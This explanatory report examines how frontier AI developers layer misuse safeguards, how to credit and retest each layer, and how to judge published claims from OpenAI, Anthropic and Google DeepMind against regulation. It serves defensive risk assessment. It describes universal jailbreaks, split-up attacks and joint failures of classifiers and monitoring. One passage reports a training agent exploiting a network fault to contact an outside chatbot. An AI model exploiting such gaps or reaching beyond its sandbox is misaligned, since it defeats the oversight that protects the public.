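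The rule makes sense where engineers rely on standard values, because a small error could wipe out a small credit. It is less suitable for a developer who has measured how each layer performs after the others fail. That developer can treat the safeguards as one layer and test them together, but the test would have to be large. Showing that at most 4.35% of campaigns succeed would require 68 independent teams to try and all fail, and a stack that only just met that limit would pass one time in 20.

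Purdue University also rules out credit for staff training and preventive maintenance. Red-teaming and jailbreak bounties similarly help the classifier and other layers keep working, so their benefit should appear in those layers' test results and earn no separate credit.

### The case against awarding numbers

One objection to the whole calculation is that exact figures can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A manager who sees a risk reduction factor of 23 may never ask about its uncertainty range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, but advises against basing decisions directly on its figures without further validation, because some of the estimates come from language models.

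Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. They note that qualitative arguments are accepted in safety engineering and most safety cases for frontier AI have been qualitative so far.

Even the nuclear industry does without frequency estimates for some failures. According to the 2026 consultation edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, engineers often have too little data to calculate plausible frequencies for the sudden failure of metal components such as pressure vessels, so they rely mainly on established engineering practice. This is a serious precedent, because nuclear engineers have far more experience with pressure vessels than anyone has with AI safeguards. But AI developers have no comparable body of established practice.

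The main reply is that a company that leaves the number out still assumes one. If it expects 50 campaigns and tolerates 0.5 successes a year, releasing the model assumes that at most 1% of campaigns will succeed. Vague wording can also hide the assumption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's framework that mentions "a high overall recall rate" for refusals but sets no threshold. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard catches. Both 90% and 99.9% might count as high, but a safeguard with 90% recall lets through 100 times as many harmful requests.

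*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that numbers let decision-makers set and enforce concrete thresholds. It also argues that there is considerable value in modeling how harm happens before adding numbers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that firms or regulators will inevitably have to quantify these risks, even under light regulation, but acknowledges that nobody can list all the events that matter. An estimate like the company's therefore covers only the scenario it describes.

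Clymer and colleagues take a middle position. They believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but that experts can judge the easy cases without one, such as when evading the safeguards would take far more time than the AI's help would save.

The numbers are more useful for comparing options than for declaring a deployment safe. No classifier can meet the target while 2% of campaigns avoid every safeguard. That finding depends on only two inputs and the target, but the estimate of 2.2 successes a year depends on five inputs, all of them uncertain. A developer who publishes such an estimate should include its inputs and range, and round the risk reduction factor to "about 20".

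### What ends a credit

Because a test result describes only the system as tested, six kinds of event should end the credit based on it.

| Event | Credit that ends | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All credit for safeguards that act on the model's text or behaviour | An attack on the whole stack with the new version |
| New classifier version or threshold | The classifier's credit, and monitoring's figure for campaigns that the classifier misses | A new classifier test and new planted campaigns |
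| Change of vendor | That safeguard's credit, and permission to multiply it by any other | A new dependence map and a joint test |
| Patch trained on data that several safeguards share | Permission to multiply those safeguards' figures | A joint test on inputs that none of them trained on |
| Outage that lets traffic through | The credit of every safeguard that was down | A repair, a test that the safeguard now blocks traffic when it fails, and a review of what got through |
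| Discovery of a universal jailbreak | The credit of every safeguard it defeats | A fix, then a new attack by testers who know the jailbreak |

A model change counts even if the provider makes it without notice, as happened with one of the judges in Yang's experiment. A patch trained on shared data is easier to overlook because it is an improvement. If the company adds the same new jailbreaks to the training data for its classifier and its monitoring, both will get better at stopping them, but the attacks that still get past one may become more likely to get past the other.

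During an outage, the remaining safeguards may provide much less protection than before. If the classifier is down and monitoring depends on its flags, only refusal training and the identity checks are left. Refusal training then gets its own credit of 0.5, and the chance that a campaign succeeds is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.22, five times the usual figure. ONR expects a nuclear operator to justify in advance how many parts of a safety system may be out of service at once, and for how long. An AI developer could set similar limits and restrict the model's riskiest functions when an outage exceeds them.

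A universal jailbreak could be worse. Suppose it defeats refusal training and the classifier, monitoring receives no flags, and every criminal group obtains it. Only the identity checks would remain, and about 41% of campaigns would succeed. At 50 campaigns a year, the company would expect to use up its tolerance of 0.5 successes in about nine days. Clymer and colleagues' example allows a month for corrections, which would be much too long. They recommend practising the response before release, so that staff know they can improve the safeguards or restrict access in time.

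Somebody also has to notice when a credit ends. Eslamimehr proposes a release record, signed by separate safety and security approvers, that identifies the exact model, prompt, tools and routing, lists unresolved problems and carries an expiry date. Any material change cancels the approval, and the system has to go offline until reviewers re-evaluate it and sign a new record. The signing service exists only as a specification, but a developer could get much of the benefit from a release process that prevents a version from starting without a current test result.

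### How often to retest

Some failures happen without any visible event. In a plant, a valve can stick months before anyone needs it. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, in which they operate the equipment to check that it still works. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of a hidden fault rises over time until a test reveals it and somebody repairs it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the average probability that the equipment is out of order:

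PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the number of dangerous faults a year and T is the time between tests in years. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The formula assumes repairs take very little time.

A classifier can develop hidden faults too. For instance, an engineer might change the routing so that some requests no longer reach it. Suppose that in the example, a fault like this cuts off all traffic to the classifier twice a year, with no error message. The classifier then fails on every campaign during these faults and on 10% of campaigns at other times.

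| Time between tests | Average share of time with a hidden fault | Classifier's failure probability | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.003 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| One week | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| One month | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| Three months | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4.8 |

A short automatic daily test could send known harmful requests through the live system and check that the classifier blocks them. Quarterly testing would more than double the number of successes.

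The analogy with a plant is limited because HSE restricts the formula to equipment that faces no more than about one demand a year. HSE also advises keeping the demand rate multiplied by the test interval far below 1, so that tests find faults before a real demand occurs. With 50 campaigns a year, this product is about 1 for weekly tests and 0.14 for daily ones, so the company should prefer daily tests. The table also assumes that campaigns arrive at random, but criminals who notice a fault will hurry to use it.

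A short test finds only some kinds of fault. HSE illustrates this with a valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If engineers test it fully every four years, its PFD is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect just over half of the faults, reduces the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the remaining faults stay hidden until the full test.

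Known harmful requests are a partial test in the same sense. They detect that a classifier is switched off, but not that somebody has found a new way round it. Only a fresh attack on the stack can detect that, and the interval between attacks must allow for repair time. If one universal jailbreak appears each year, testers attack once a month and always find it, and a fix takes three days, the jailbreak remains usable for an average of 15 + 3 = 18 days, twice the nine days in which the imaginary company would use up its tolerance.

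Monthly attacks are therefore too infrequent for this company, so it should keep a red team or a bounty programme running throughout the deployment, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. For monitoring, it could plant a few campaigns each month and pool the results, as long as the monitoring hasn't changed. Each credit should have an expiry date based on its slowest necessary test, and if the company misses that date, the failure probability goes back to 1.

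## Judge a developer's claim of layered protection

An outside reviewer usually has to judge a claim of layered protection from a blog post, a safety framework or a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). These documents rarely contain all the measurements needed for a full estimate. Eight questions help the reviewer decide how much credit the claim deserves.

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
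|---|---|---|
| 1. Which scenario does the claim cover? | One actor with a stated skill and budget, one harm and one version of the product | "Misuse" or "bad actors" in general |
| 2. What counts as a failure? | A successful campaign, with the number of tries and accounts allowed | A percentage of harmful requests blocked |
| 3. Does each layer stop users or contain the model? | A separate list for each danger | One list that mixes identity checks with barriers around training |
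| 4. What does each layer stop by itself? | A miss rate at the deployed threshold, the false refusals at that threshold and the result without the layer | "Highly effective", or a perfect score on an undescribed test |
| 5. What do the layers share? | A list of shared models, data, staff and exemptions, and a count of the inputs that every layer missed | "If one layer fails, the others will catch it" |
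| 6. Has anyone attacked the whole stack? | Attackers who adapt, with the number of attempts and successes | A fixed list of public jailbreaks |
| 7. Who ran the tests? | Named outsiders who can publish unfavourable results | The developer's own staff, or unnamed partners |
| 8. What would end the credit? | Named events, an expiry date and a person who has to act | A promise of continual improvement |

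If a developer's claim doesn't specify a scenario or what counts as one failure, it doesn't support any number. If the developer has only tested the layers separately, the evidence justifies credit for only the best layer. If the developer doesn't specify what would end the credit, the credit applies only to the version that testers attacked.

A missing answer does not prove that the safeguards are weak. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, such as the exact rules for flagging an account. They can still publish how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, or let an outsider check the details in private and report the findings.

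### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers models from training to public release. The company uses several layers to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains the four layers. Each can protect against users, the model itself, or both.

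| Layer | Against users | Against the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Trains the model to behave as its developer intends |
| Security and sandboxing | Limits the files, tools and networks that a user can reach through the model | Keeps the model in an isolated environment |
| Blocking safeguards | Stop dangerous requests | Stop dangerous actions |
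| Monitoring and response | Finds customers who misuse the model | Finds unexpected behaviour by the model |

Only protection against users counts in a misuse scenario, and much of the post is about safeguards that don't protect against users. For example, OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That figure describes the company's control over its own research jobs, so it doesn't show how quickly staff would cut off a customer.

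The post's only claim of independence also concerns the model. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. It doesn't claim that its safeguards against misuse by users are independent, or report how often those safeguards fail together.

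The incident also shows why a reviewer should ask about response times as well as detection. If OpenAI took as long to stop a customer, a cloud intrusion like the three-hour one in Anthropic's threat report would be almost over by the time it acted.

After public release, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and later investigation, according to 日本時事新聞. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps against attackers who split up their work, but investigation comes too late to prevent harm that takes an hour. OpenAI also counts vetted access through Daybreak (for cybersecurity) and Rosalind (for the life sciences) as protection.

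OpenAI says that at each stage it judges "whether the combined protections are sufficient". This is the right thing to judge, but to check its conclusion an outsider also needs the standard for "sufficient" and the test results. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an older statement of principles, says the company stacks interventions "to create safety through redundancy", but stacking creates redundancy only if the second safeguard works when the first has failed.

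Outside parties test OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A reviewer should distinguish this testing from the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these agreements support OpenAI's commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to independent assessments of its safety controls. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments cover models "during training and internal use", so they will provide little evidence about customers who misuse a model.

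The publication terms for one of those assessments are still a useful example for the seventh question, because a test of misuse safeguards could use the same terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a figure for one combination of safeguards: model training, classifiers, API limits and investigations. OpenAI uses them together to prevent attackers from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy without safeguards. In an internal test with adaptive automated attackers, the average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

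This claim does well on several of the questions, because it specifies the attack, compares two systems and uses attackers who adapt. But the ratio of 270 is not a risk reduction factor, because both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests, and the 54.0% comes from a model that already had safeguards. It also matters what the 0.2% is a percentage of. If it were the chance of success on each independent try, an attacker with 100 tries would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also doesn't show how well OpenAI's safeguards stop someone from building a weapon.

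OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also uses the word "layer", numbering the company's internal monitors from Layer 0 to Layer 3. They include activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour and an agent that investigates. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model in internal traffic, so a reviewer should not count them as safeguards against misuse by customers.

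### Anthropic's system card and risk report

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5's return lists refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, all of which protect against misuse by users. Anthropic acknowledges that each is imperfect alone, but says the mechanisms "when combined make the model very difficult to misuse". The sentence does not specify who would find misuse difficult or how much of the difficulty comes from combining the mechanisms.

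Two tests from the launch in June illustrate common weaknesses in the evidence for such claims. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks in an internal test, which included no attempts to evade them. When an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests. Neither result shows how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker who adapts over a long campaign. Amazon's researchers later found a way around the cyber safeguards that these tests had not revealed.

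The September system card for Fable 5.1 gives better answers. It names outside testers, reports how many queries they sent, and includes the split-up tasks that produced working exploits. A reviewer can calculate an interval from those counts. The tests cover only the model and its classifiers, so they do not support separate credit for account monitoring or access checks.

The card also shows why safeguards credited on one model should not automatically get the same credit on the next. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models for cyber work at the time. Fable 5.1's safeguards are meant to block largely the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. Each request that gets through may lead to more damage with a stronger model, so risk can rise even if the miss rate stays the same.

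Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains the clearest recent case for withdrawing credit from a safeguard. The company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it, the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), though the rating stayed no higher than "low".

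Any miss rate that Anthropic had measured for these classifiers could have been accurate throughout the eleven months, even though the classifiers were certain to fail on contractor chats. A daily test through the public product would not have found the gap, so the developer has to send test requests through every route by which people reach the model, including routes for staff and contractors. An assessor could still credit the classifiers for that period in a scenario about an outside customer, but not in one about a malicious contractor.

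Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and a reviewer should credit it for candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, but has to presume that the company is not silently omitting the worst. An outside audit could test that presumption.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) assesses misuse safeguards as a set. When a model reaches a capability that could contribute to severe harm, the company develops safeguards, tests them through red-teaming and threat modelling, and prepares a safety case. A governance body reviews the case before general release. This process could include evidence about safeguards failing together, but the framework gives no joint failure rate and no rule for crediting a second safeguard.

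The company's 2025 paper on its approach to technical AGI safety answers the third question more clearly than most documents do. It treats misuse by people separately from misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's wishes. Against misuse, it proposes safety training, monitoring, access restrictions and protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Protecting the weights helps if the actor might steal the model, but not if the actor is a customer with an ordinary account. The paper gives no joint failure rate either.

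### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the pause, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic must get better at flagging misuse before the pause ends. The company also delayed early training of its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay concerns security and alignment, so it isn't evidence about misuse filters.

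In June, Anthropic had called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The two statements are compatible because filters adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one.

The pause suggests that the filters provide much of the protection for models that anyone can use. Suppose a company tolerates one successful misuse campaign in 100 and has three other layers that fail independently, each one time in ten. Those layers alone would let through one campaign in 1,000, so the company would not have to wait for better filters. A company that does wait probably thinks its other layers fail more often than that, or expects them to fail along with the filters. For example, if account monitoring starts from the filters' flags, it is likely to miss misuse that the filters fail to flag.

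"Better at flagging misuse" could also partly mean fewer false alarms, since Fable 5's cautious filters caught many harmless requests. The reported condition for ending the pause includes no miss rate or test, so an outsider cannot tell when Anthropic has met it. The pause also covers only general release. If Anthropic offered a new model to vetted customers in the meantime, it would be relying more on its access checks.

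The pause is still a stronger answer to the eighth question than a written promise. Anthropic has withheld products because it considers a safeguard inadequate, and Amodei acknowledges that the delays are costly.

### What outside reviews found

The research organisation SaferAI scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, reports a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall by making commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

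Some of the weakest areas matter directly for layered protection:

- All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a tolerable frequency, a reviewer cannot tell whether a risk reduction factor of 20 is enough.
- For risk analysis and evaluation, even the best commitments combined would score only 39%.
- Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.
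- Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development.

SaferAI also wants developers to pair each risk threshold with a measurable threshold for how well their safeguards work. A failure rate for the whole stack would suit that purpose. The scores, now a year old, are based on written commitments, and mostly on whether those commitments exist, so they do not show how well any company's safeguards work in practice.

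Developers often have no good answer to the first question in the table. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that "most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios". A developer without a list of scenarios may make one general claim about several that need separate estimates.

Two widely used accounts of layered safeguards give little help in judging whether the layers are independent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that if one safeguard fails, others "may still succeed", and its version of the Swiss cheese diagram presents layering flawed techniques as a way to get what can be "much stronger protection". Neither statement adds that the layers need different weaknesses.

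The four layers are training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and society's resilience. Watermarks, which help people trace AI-generated content, are an example of monitoring after deployment. A watermark could help against fake images, but it would not stop someone from following instructions for a weapon, so it fails the test of specificity in the weapon scenario.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore describe the same system as blocking about 93% of attacks or as failing about half the time, depending on whether it counts single attempts or sets of ten.

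The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations advises developers to test safeguards both separately and together, because safeguards that work alone may have weaknesses when combined. It notes that internal testers may share their organisation's blind spots, and that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to combine results from such tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

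But the report calls layers "complementary" without explaining how to check that they are. It says a classifier can be another instance of the model it protects, and lists cost and attacks carried out in small steps among the drawbacks. It does not mention that one jailbreak might fool both instances.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 paper from the policy research institute IAPS, already recommended that developers use "multiple independent measures" for their most important safety activities. A developer could turn this recommendation into a testable claim by counting how often the measures fail together.

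### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Under the code's safety and security chapter, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and there should be a safety margin in case someone gets round them. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

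California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply safeguards, review whether these are adequate, and use third parties to assess them. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A vague promise of "defence in depth" would be hard to break, so the law may give developers a reason to avoid precise commitments.

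New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

None of the three requires developers to show that their safeguards fail independently or to report how often the safeguards fail together. In such rules, "independence" generally means the assessor's independence from the developer. The White House Accord uses the word the same way. By contrast, the process-plant standard IEC 61511 requires designers to assess common causes of failure between protection layers. A European regulator could reasonably ask for whole-stack results as evidence that safeguards withstand attack, but the code does not prescribe a test for joint failure.

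A reviewer should also check which document contains a claim, because a commitment that appears only in a voluntary policy may not carry the legal penalty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code. It notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy, as thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

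In his November essay, Amodei calls for stricter requirements, including broader risk assessments and mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a legal specification could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. A requirement to attack the whole stack and publish the number of attempts and successes would be harder to satisfy with general language, as long as the assessor chose the attackers.
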